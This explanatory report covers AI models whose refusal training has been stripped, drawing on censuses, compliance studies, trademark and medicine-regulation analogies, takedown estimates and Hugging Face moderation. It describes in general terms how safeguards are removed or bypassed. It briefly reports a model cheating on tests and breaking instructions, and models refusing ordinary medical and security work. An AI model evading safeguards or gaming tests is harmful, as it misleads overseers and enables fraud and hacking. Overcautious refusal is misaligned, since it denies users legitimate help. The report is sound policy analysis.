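# Safeguard-stripped AI models and the lessons of counterfeit product enforcement

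## What a safeguard-stripped model is, and what counts as a counterfeit

A safeguard-stripped model is a copy of an AI language model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Such copies start from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published open-weight models. Other people then alter, shrink and rename these models and build them into apps, but the developer's safety tests cover only the original.

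Medicines, phone chargers and toys were reaching buyers under false names or without legally required tests long before stripped AI models appeared. Governments and sellers have responded with customs seizures, liability for marketplaces, platform checks and codes printed on packs. Whether any of these measures would work on stripped models depends on what exactly is wrong with those models, most of which are not counterfeits.

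### Weights, trained refusal and filters

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers. These numbers are the weights, and they determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses "open-weight" for any model whose weights the public can download. "Open source" would usually be too generous, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves. For a sense of scale, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion weights for the larger of two models, in a file of 60.8 gibibytes. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. (A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model, its training and its tests.)

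Developers build refusal into a model's weights late in training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and after that stage it will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Post-training follows. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the training program adjusts the weights towards answers that score well, such as refusals to help with a crime. OpenAI taught its two models to refuse with a method it calls deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports that one of Meta's small models scored 17.5 points higher on safety after post-training than before.

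A finished model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate part, so every downloaded copy includes it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, anyone who has the weights can remove that tendency quickly and cheaply.

Filters are separate programs that a company can place around a model it runs on its own servers. They check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The company can also watch for misuse and close accounts. The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), compared the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with those of American closed models running without their system-level safeguards. The public gets those American models with the safeguards on.

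A file of weights contains none of this machinery. OpenAI warned adopters of its open models that some of them would have to build extra safeguards to match the protections on its own service. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, and it may help an honest app builder, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial for users to disable. They also point out that a company that keeps the weights can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

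### Derivatives and the people who pass them on

The official release is the model as its developer published it, with the safeguards and tests the developer chose. A derivative is any model made from another by training it further, editing its weights, merging it with a different model or compressing it. Most derivatives serve legitimate purposes, such as adapting a model to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. Allowing this kind of adaptation is much of the reason developers publish weights.

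A stripped derivative is a modified model whose maker deliberately removed its trained tendency to refuse. Thousands circulate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reports that unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and 20 modified ones with 80.0%. In the pilot test described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism, while the full sample of 27 models, including those two, refused outright 57% of the time. The two studies used different prompts, so their figures shouldn't be compared with each other, but both show that the original models don't reliably refuse unsafe requests and that stripping makes them far more likely to comply.

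A compressed copy is a model stored at lower numerical precision so that it runs on ordinary computers. The larger OpenAI model would take up about 218 gibibytes at sixteen bits per weight, but OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, which reduced the file to 60.8 gibibytes. OpenAI compressed this model itself and carried out post-training on the compressed form, so a compressed model has not necessarily been tampered with. Very often, though, the compression is done by a repackager, someone who converts and republishes models that others made or altered. Repackagers usually publish on a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Ollama that hosts models for download. Several of these labels can apply to one file. For example, a hobbyist might strip a model, a repackager might compress the result, and an app builder might download the compressed copy, leaving three people unknown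 to the user between the user and the laboratory.

### Why a test of the original says little about a copy

A derivative's weights differ from the ones the developer tested. The evidence on how much this matters is more mixed than the usual warnings suggest.

Han and Takahashi ran public derivatives and their official releases through the same 15 benchmarks. In one family, built on the small Meta model, the average safety score was 4.9 points below the official release. That average should exclude one of the eight models, the raw model from before post-training; without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The spread is more informative than the average, since one derivative lost 14.2 points and another gained 6.2. A model whose name advertises removed refusals lost only 1.9 points, so the label on a stripped derivative doesn't reliably indicate how it will behave. A second family, built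 on Alibaba's Qwen, showed no average loss of safety.

Other measurements suggest that retraining makes models more harmful. In *SafeGene* (2026), ordinary further training on four tasks, across five model families, raised the average share of harmful requests that succeeded from 32.21% to 39.91%. But *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that retrained models sometimes answer safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges cannot score reliably, and that changing the benchmark or judge can change the conclusion. These results support only a modest conclusion, that the original's safety score does not predict the copy's in either direction, so someone has to test the copy.

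One kind of test does carry over to derivatives. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained its own hostile versions of it, in biology and chemistry and in hacking, and its safety advisers concluded that even these fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability. The result estimates the worst that others could make from the file, so it applies to every derivative, at least until someone finds a better training method. But it covers only dangerous skill, and no test of the original can establish whether a given copy will refuse a request for help with fraud.

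Documentation does not solve this problem either. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card and 75.2% had some safety information, but they warn that this information gets lost or goes out of date as people modify and republish a model. If someone republishes an altered model with the original card, any test results on the card are for the original model.

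### Counterfeits in trademark law

The most widely shared legal definition of a counterfeit comes from TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. It defines counterfeit trademark goods as goods, including packaging, that carry without authorization a registered trademark, or a mark indistinguishable from it in its essential aspects, and that thereby infringe the owner's rights in the country of import. The definition does not depend on quality, so it covers a well-made fake handbag but not a heater that catches fire but is sold under its maker's own name.

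Ordinary trademark infringement is broader than counterfeiting. According to 2017 training slides from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, it also covers signs that are merely similar to a registered mark, if the owner can show that the public is likely to be confused. Counterfeiting is the most flagrant form of infringement, and American criminal law defines it narrowly. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that a counterfeit mark is "spurious", meaning not genuine or authentic. In 2006 the U.S. Congress ruled out criminal cases over repackaging genuine goods without intent to deceive or confuse, and the summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Trafficking in Counterfeit Goods or Services*, dated April 2026, still includes that exception.

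The treaty covers copying itself under a second category, pirated copyright goods, which are copies made without the right holder's consent. Developers of open-weight models usually give that consent. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the top 500 models carry permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and redistribute them. They also doubt that copyright protects weights. Someone who republishes an official model under such a licence, and states its source and what has changed, is doing what the developer has allowed.

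### Three classes of bad medicine, applied to models

Health officials found that "counterfeit" was a poor word for dangerous products. The World Health Organization (WHO) used to use the term "substandard/spurious/falsely-labelled/falsified/counterfeit". According to Health Policy Watch's *Substandard, Falsified Medicines Not About IP, Geneva Experts Say*, the problem was that "counterfeit" belongs to trademark law. WHO's member states dropped the word in May 2017. WHO's *Definitions of Substandard and Falsified (SF) Medical Products* now has three classes, and each has a fair counterpart among AI models.

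Falsified products "deliberately/fraudulently misrepresent their identity, composition or source". The equivalent for AI models is a repository on a hub that poses as a well-known laboratory's own page. Even a perfect copy of the official release is falsified if it is posted there, because the page misrepresents its source. If the impostor also uses the laboratory's registered trademark, the copy may well be a counterfeit too. *Falsified medical products*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, makes clear that the health definition covers adulteration but not intellectual property. A stripped derivative passed off as the official release is therefore also falsified, because its composition is misrepresented.

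Substandard products are authorized ones that fail their quality standards or specifications. The nearest equivalent among models is a badly compressed copy of an official model. The repackager may have been honest about the source but compressed the model so poorly that the copy makes mistakes the original would not. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, compressed models generally stay good enough for most practical purposes, so only the badly compressed ones belong in this class. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can test a medicine against a written specification, while a model has at best the scores on its model card, with no agreed margin for how far a copy may fall below them.

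Unregistered products are sold in a market whose regulator has not evaluated or approved them. An openly labelled stripped derivative fits this class. Its maker states what it is, and it may work exactly as described, but it has not had the testing that the official release had. Taken literally, though, the class is too broad for models, because no equivalent of a medicines agency has to approve each one before sale. Even the pre-release review that an American executive order called for in June 2026 is voluntary. For models, "unregistered" can only mean that the copy has not had whatever testing the original's developer chose to do, which is a much weaker standard than a medicine has to meet.

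This third case is the typical stripped model, and it is usually not a counterfeit. The downloader wants a model without safeguards and gets one, as the label promised, just as buyers of devices that disable a car's emission controls get what they want. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found its models by searching names, tags and descriptions for words that advertise missing safeguards. Its results show that a good part of the trade is open, but they cannot show that hidden stripped models are rare, because the search would miss them.

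The word "usually" is needed for two reasons. First, makers of stripped derivatives often keep the original model's name in the title, and a trademark owner could object, especially since the American exception protects genuine goods and an altered model is arguably no longer genuine. Labeling the model openly is still a good defense against a claim of confusion. Second, someone who knowingly downloads a stripped model can build the same file into an app without telling the app's users, who then don't know what they are talking to even though nobody deceived the downloader.

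### Five questions for each case

A single word like "counterfeit" cannot sort these situations. Five questions do it better, for goods and models alike.

- Who is deceived? It may be the person who downloads or buys, someone further along, or nobody. Codes and signatures that prove origin help people who want the genuine article, and are of little use against a buyer who wants the altered one.
- Who is harmed? With a bad medicine it is generally the patient. With a stripped model it may be a stranger whom the user defrauds, and who never saw a label of any kind.
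- Which standard does the item miss? A trademark, a specification and a safety approval are different standards, with different people to enforce them, and for models the last two barely exist.
- Where is the point of control, the place that most items must pass and where someone can check them? The treaty's rules on counterfeits rely on customs officers, who can hold a shipment at the border. A model hub is the closest equivalent for a download, and a weaker one, since copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere are out of its reach.
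- Who can a court or a regulator make pay? The candidates are the original developer, the person who stripped the model, the repackager, the hub and the app builder, often in different countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should answer for open-weight models that others modify for harmful purposes, and Casper and colleagues add that each further round of modification and redistribution makes it harder to tell.

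## Language models with refusals removed: who makes, copies and uses them

Often, a producer removes the refusals from an official release, and a separate repackager compresses and republishes the result before it reaches a user. The fullest account of this supply chain is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a census of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 that the company 10a Labs published in September 2026.

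### Many producers, few repackagers

10a Labs searched the hub for 55 telltale terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had posted. This yielded 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is a page on the hub with its own files). OpenAI's GPT-5 then discarded about 30% as false hits and labelled 3,471 as original stripped models, 8,164 as compressed copies, 547 as merges and 178 as training datasets. The same weights posted on two pages count twice.

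At least 1,055 producers made the originals. Of these, 61% published only one model, while the 22 most prolific made 31% of the total. Repackagers are mostly different people, as only 24% of producers also repackage models. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 repackagers, but three of them posted 52% of all the compressed copies. The largest takes public requests, in about 3,000 discussions so far, so users can influence which models it compresses.

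Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one producer's 192 models have about 1,800 copies made by other people, or more than nine each.

Supply is also growing faster. In late 2025 someone published a program that automates the alteration, and new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. If uploads drove use, the number of apps built on stripped models should have jumped at the same time.

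### Why use follows ease of installation

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, where programmers publish code, that build in a stripped model, recommend one or use one by default. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the surge in production of stripped models. This coincided with the maturing of Ollama, which lets users install a model with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. One family of stripped models, available by default in Ollama's catalogue, powers 30% of the applications.

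The explanation is plausible because app developers want a file that fits on a customer's laptop and installs reliably, and new originals don't help them until someone compresses those models. But the evidence is only a coincidence in timing. Official open-weight models also improved during 2025, and AI coding tools made small apps quicker to write. 10a Labs did not separate these possible causes.

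Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* uses download counts to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Compressed copies made up 47.5% of the repositories in the study but only 10.1% of the tracked downloads. Sokhansanj inferred that people mostly use uncompressed models of around eight billion weights, which fit on a good consumer graphics card.

That 10.1% is probably too low, partly because Hugging Face's counter misses installs through Ollama. It also fits badly with the same paper's finding that one account had 21.5% of all tracked downloads, since that repackager tops 10a Labs' list of people who post compressed copies. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled files as uncompressed, which may explain the mismatch. The two studies don't settle how much actual use goes through compressed copies, though the case that easy installation matters is fairly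 good for apps.

### Apps, paid services and criminal forums

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises documents with a stripped model counts as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group at 37%, followed by security tools and document processing at 16% each. Few of these programs are popular. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, an average of seven each.

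The share of applications judged malicious was much smaller in a manual review. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), two security specialists examined GitHub projects over seven days. They agreed that 229 ran on uncensored models, and judged most of those benign and 14, about 6%, malicious. All 14 were for erotic or hateful role-play or storytelling. The gap arises partly because many of 10a Labs' applications appeared later and partly because the definitions differ. The 25% is best read as an upper-end estimate that nobody has checked.

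Businesses use the stripped models and tools that hobbyists share, and they also add to the supply. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to 144 models, including mainstream closed ones. The company paid a well-known producer to strip a model by the French developer Mistral. Repackagers then posted 73 free copies of the result, and 77 GitHub projects now use either that model or the company's own service. The company also offers a model that somebody stripped with the free automated program.

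Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services running on uncensored models, most of them for erotic role-play. Twenty-five used a model whose licence restricts commercial use. One service had over 14,000 active users, charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month and renamed its models, which concealed their origin from subscribers. Services like these have prices, customers and payment accounts that a court or regulator can act on, which anonymous producers rarely have.

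Criminal use is harder to measure. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, and 32 of them concerned uncensored models. Most of the 32 promoted applications, while in the rest experienced users taught others how to set up their own models instead of paying for a criminal service. A beginner who follows that advice leaves no record with any seller, so the number of listings is a poor measure of the number of users.

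### What the altered models do

Sokhansanj put 50 prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%, counting partial answers as compliance. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the altered models, from an earlier version of the paper. Size made no systematic difference, and some models of 14 billion weights complied as often as ones five times larger. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, which included scripts for defrauding people, was roughly zero in the unaltered models and more than 75% in the altered ones.

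GPT-5 graded the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied, so the grading is less of a concern than the choice of models. Sokhansanj chose large, recent representatives of the main model families rather than a random sample, and the five unaltered models are not the originals of all 20 altered models. One of the unaltered models, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests.

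Lin and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction in a separate test. They gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 models they had flagged as uncensored and to 22 with safety training. The uncensored models answered without refusing 69.3% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the others. The researchers used a cruder method to detect refusals, searching for 227 stock phrases. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that alteration works.

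### Why the censuses disagree

Lin and colleagues mapped 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets, linking models and datasets to the ones they were made from. They used 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 1,218 known to have safety training to train a neural network to infer which of the rest were uncensored from their descriptions and their neighbours on the map. The network can therefore detect an uncensored model even if its description is uninformative, for example when its maker trained it on data from which someone had deleted the refusals. It flagged 11,598 models.

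| | 10a Labs | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | early March 2026 | 9 September 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
| How they sorted candidates | One pass by GPT-5 | Keywords and filtering rules | Relations between models |
| Check on the sorting | None | None reported for the full set | Known cases, plus tests of 106 models |
| Total | 12,360 repositories, including 178 datasets | 8,608 repositories | 11,598 models |
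| Compressed copies | 66% | 47.5% | 74.5% |

The three totals are less comparable than they look because the teams counted different things. Lin and colleagues counted any model without safeguards, including models that never had them. Their most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is a raw model that Mistral itself published without any safety training. Sokhansanj's search terms included "role-play", so that count may include fiction models that still refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs tried to count only models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, but its study period includes the surge that followed the automated program.

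The 10a Labs census is weakest in how it sorted candidates. GPT-5 read each one once, no human checked a sample, and the company did not measure the error rate. In a similar test by Lin and colleagues, a Llama model judging other models from their descriptions alone was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching and 98.9% for the researchers' own method. GPT-5 is better at interpreting text than that Llama model, so its error rate may well be lower, but nobody knows. The count of compressed copies is probably the most reliable figure, because the repository's name usually shows the compressed format, whereas classifying applications as malicious or ambiguous takes far more judgement.

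All three studies start from Hugging Face, and none counts users. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the whole set, compared with 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. The studies agree that activity is concentrated in a few accounts. In Sokhansanj's count, the top five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%.

### What a takedown would remove

Such concentration suggests an obvious remedy, which is to close the biggest accounts. 10a Labs' figures allow a rough calculation. The 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies make 11,635 repositories. The three largest repackagers posted 4,205 of them:

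4,205 ÷ 11,635 ≈ 36%

The 22 largest producers made 31% of the originals, or about 1,076:

1,076 ÷ 11,635 ≈ 9%

Closing three accounts would therefore remove about four times as many files as closing 22. But one of the three repackagers has converted more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which are in the census, so closing that account would mostly remove ordinary models.

The hub would remove a larger share of the files if it also deleted the copies that other people made of a producer's work. The producer with 192 originals and 1,800 copies would then alone account for 17% of all files. The share for the 22 largest producers would rise from 9% to about 31%, assuming that repackagers copied their models at the average rate. The hub would need to know each file's ancestry to find these copies, and 10a Labs could not trace 6.3% of its entries even as far as an official release.

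Copies on other sites make either kind of takedown less effective. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other hubs, mostly two Chinese ones. If the same share applied here, taking down the three repackagers' files would put about 24% of all the files out of public reach instead of 36%, and taking down the 22 producers' files would remove about 6% instead of 9%. Those lower figures don't account for copies on Ollama or private disks. If the three repackagers were removed, all 3,471 originals would remain online, and any of a thousand other repackagers could compress them again.

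One of the three repackagers has disappeared from Hugging Face since the census, along with its 936 copies. Nobody has measured how this affected the models' availability. 10a Labs says the models persist elsewhere but gives no count. A useful count would cover models rather than files, because a model becomes hard to get only when its last easily accessible copy is gone. On these figures, account closures could make stripped models less convenient to get for a while, but could not make them scarce.

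### What a capable stripped model could do

The models in these censuses are mostly small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% have between three and eight billion weights, which makes them small enough for a home computer and much smaller than the best official releases. The best official releases have become much more capable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, matched the hacking skill of a closed Anthropic model from February.

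Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Its developer, Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China), had trained it to find software vulnerabilities and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu then published the weights.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and published the results on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build a complete exploit, a working program that takes advantage of a flaw, on its own. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts when given known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier, did so in 56. On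 100 further tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Claude Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero. The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview are too small to rank one above the other.

In another trial, a researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer.

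These tests used the official release, but they show the capabilities that someone with a stripped derivative would have. Fasano and colleagues got past the official release's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Removing the refusals altogether costs about $1,200, according to Vonk's report on the study.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in warning about GLM-5.3, just as chip makers and others have an interest in open models. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) contrasts the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with those of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. But Anthropic is not alone in its view of the model's capability, since CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight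 model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model carried out some multistage attacks successfully and sometimes broke its instructions.

It is much less clear whether the capability has led to harm. On 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which had been openly available for more than a month (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By the end of the month he was less sure, and described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that October as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Those disclosures don't show that open-weight models were responsible. But the lack of attributed attacks isn't very reassuring either, since an attacker who runs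 a downloaded model leaves no log with any AI company.

For now, the models that are easiest to get and run are usually not the most capable. Repackagers mostly serve people with laptops and graphics cards, while the largest open-weight models may still need rented servers, as Sokhansanj notes. The need for servers limits casual users more than it limits a criminal group with a budget.

### The case for models that refuse less

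Security workers have good reason to complain that safeguards block legitimate work. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its own systems and sent the attack logs to closed models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran themselves, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The episode supports using open-weight models with fewer refusals for security work. But the staff used the official release, so the episode doesn't show that anyone needed a version with the refusals removed.

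A great deal of the demand is for fiction. Lin and colleagues examined makers' descriptions of their models and found 3,446 meant for adult role-play, 2,369 for adult storytelling and 413 for offensive security. Much of this is presumably lawful writing that mainstream services decline to help with, but some is not. Users of the subscription service described above found ways around its rules against sexual role-play involving children.

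Safety researchers also need altered models. OpenAI, for example, trained hostile versions of its own releases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions the institute's own research among the work that requires access to model weights.

Another objection is that developers block the wrong requests. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Anthropic's model refused questions about diagnosing standard inherited metabolic diseases, and anatomy and physiology questions of the kind that medical students face every year. The objection is stronger for political requests. Some of the 50 "unsafe" prompts in Sokhansanj's test come from Chinese content rules, including requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence and a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. A model that answers those prompts has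 become less safe only by the standards of the Chinese authorities, and the 80.0% average includes such answers.

However, stripping removes the refusals that prevent harm along with the ones people complain about. Someone who wants the poem gets a model that will also write a script for defrauding pensioners, and once that model is on a hub, anyone can get it. Most of these complaints have narrower remedies. Sokhansanj suggests models whose values communities or individuals could adjust, so that people who dislike one set of refusals don't have to remove them all. For security work, developers can give vetted people access to a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

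Vetting leaves the decision with the company, which some users object to, and no company is going to vet novelists. Even so, nearly all of this evidence is about misplaced refusals, so it makes a good case for fewer and better-targeted ones. The case for removing all refusals is weak outside safety research, where removing them is often the purpose of the experiment.

### Can developers make refusals harder to remove?

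Developers can make a downloaded model harder to alter, so that an attacker needs more data, computing power or skill, but they cannot make it unalterable. In their survey of open-weight risk management, Casper and colleagues treat this kind of tamper resistance as an open technical problem.

Developers can train a model in advance to resist the retraining an attacker would use to remove its refusals. But they have to guess the attack, and a model that withstands one kind of retraining may fail against another. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data. An attacker then gains less by removing the refusals, because the model contains little dangerous knowledge. This only helps with dangers that depend on specialist knowledge, such as the handling of pathogens. Fraud needs little more than the ability to write a persuasive email, and a developer cannot filter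 that out and still have a useful model. An attacker can also paste the missing information into the prompt.

There is weak evidence that some models already resist alteration better than others. Sokhansanj found that the Microsoft Phi family's share of altered models fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions, and suggested that Phi's specialised training may embed the safeguards more deeply. This explanation is a guess, since hobbyists may have preferred other models. Altered Llama models were among the less compliant in the same test, but they still complied far more often than the unaltered ones.

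More recent results show that many official open-weight releases don't refuse very reliably even before anyone modifies them. *BioTIER* (2026) scores models on whether they refuse biology requests that could help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did best among the open-weight models with 47.1%, GLM-5.2 scored 33.4%, and one DeepSeek model scored 5.6%. No open-weight model scored close to the best closed ones. Tamper resistance would add little to a model like GLM-5.3, because simple prompting gets past its refusals most of the time.

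Better methods would also protect only models released after the methods were developed. They would not change the files that producers and repackagers have already posted.

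## How Hugging Face screens the models and demos it hosts

Hugging Face has relied heavily on other people to report stripped models. It is the obvious candidate to find and remove them itself, because it can delete any file on its site.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, along with 1.5 million "Spaces", demos that visitors can use in a web browser. In September the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reported that the site had more than 18 million users and promised that it would stay open to models from every developer. Huang listed safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but did not discuss what the site should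 refuse to host.

### Rules about purpose, enforced through reports

Hugging Face had no content policy covering harmful models in the summer of 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher, uploaded a language model he had trained on over 130 million posts from a forum notorious for hate speech. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes the company's response. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo, but staff later blocked all access to the model. One user complained that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale think this is a large part of the difficulty. Rules for posts and videos mostly deal with content, but rules for models must also deal with uses the maker never intended. A model can still contain objectionable material, because it memorises some of its training data.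 Gorwa and Veale found that in 2023 neither platform law nor AI law fitted model-hosting sites well, and the companies were largely regulating themselves.

Hugging Face published a fuller policy in June 2023, and its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as the core value. The current text is dated 10 April 2025. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from the rule-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists no change to it as of 21 October 2026. The policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Before uploading a model, users must also take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that others could use it to make child abuse or pro-terror material.

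The hacking rule archived in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* covers content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A general-purpose stripped model doesn't clearly break this rule. It will write malicious code if asked, but its maker may not have designed it for any particular purpose. The programming site GitHub has a similar problem with its ban on tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. According to GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools*, its staff look at a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and outside links, and the kind of help its maintainers give users. This is a sensible way to judge purpose, but someone has to spend time reviewing each project.

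Someone must first bring a model to the attention of Hugging Face's staff. A user who reports a repository gives a reason, and the site opens a public discussion on its page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The company also accepts reports by email. According to its 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, staff can respond to a high-risk model by making it less visible, asking the owner to restrict access or make it private, or disabling access themselves.

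Reports work best when the person who finds a bad item is also the person it harms, as with a buyer who complains about a fake phone charger. But people who download a stripped model usually wanted one, and a pensioner defrauded by email has no idea which model wrote the message. A woman whose face someone has built into an image model could complain if she knew about it, but under the standard procedure she would do so publicly, on the model's own page.

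### Files to download and demos that run

Hugging Face can check a file it hosts at upload and remove it later, but it cannot see what anyone does with a downloaded copy. A Space, which is a hosted demo, runs on a server while people use it. Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU* describes a pool of graphics processors that the company shares among Spaces, free to all users. When a visitor uses one of these demos, the request and the result pass through computers that Hugging Face supplies. The company could in principle filter them, much as a laboratory that keeps its models closed filters its own service, and it can end all use of the demo by shutting the Space down.

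Open-source advocates often argue that a repository is not an undressing service, that Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for that purpose, and that blaming the host for its users' behaviour would also implicate GitHub and every cloud provider (The Next Web, *The EU is banning nudify apps*, 2026). The argument is fairly good for hosted files but weaker for Spaces, where Hugging Face may be providing the computing power that makes the picture.

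### What AI Forensics found

Bouchaud and Semenzin first examined the code of the Spaces. On 25 June 2026, AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and used the language model GLM-5.2 to read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only about 15 of these (3%) showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked the text or pictures that users submitted. Most of the 15 used a ready-made filter that returns an error if the finished image is sexually explicit.

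The 3% figure covers filters that the demos' authors wrote into their own code. The Next Web misreads it as the share of tools on which Hugging Face enforces its policy, because the figure doesn't include Spaces that the company has taken down. It also wouldn't include a filter that Hugging Face ran centrally, since that wouldn't appear in the authors' code. However, a later part of the audit suggests that no central filter was blocking requests, since hundreds of sexual requests reached the researchers.

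AI Forensics tested whether the models themselves would refuse to undress a woman in a picture, which would make missing filters matter less. It took the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces ranked highest in Hugging Face's search and gave each one plainly worded request, with no tricks. The picture was AI-generated and showed no real person. Seven models complied. The sample is small, but these are the models a visitor is likely to find first. The audit does not establish whether anyone had stripped the models of safeguards. An official release whose developer never trained it to refuse would give the same result, so a hub that looked only for stripped derivatives could miss it.

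To find out what people ask such demos to do, the researchers also put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They did not advertise these Spaces for sexual use. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Gemma 4, a Google model, sorted the requests, and a subset was checked by hand.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
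|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| To undress or otherwise sexualize the person shown | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualize someone. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognizable people, so celebrity scandals are a poor guide to who is at risk. AI Forensics could not tell how many of the other pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

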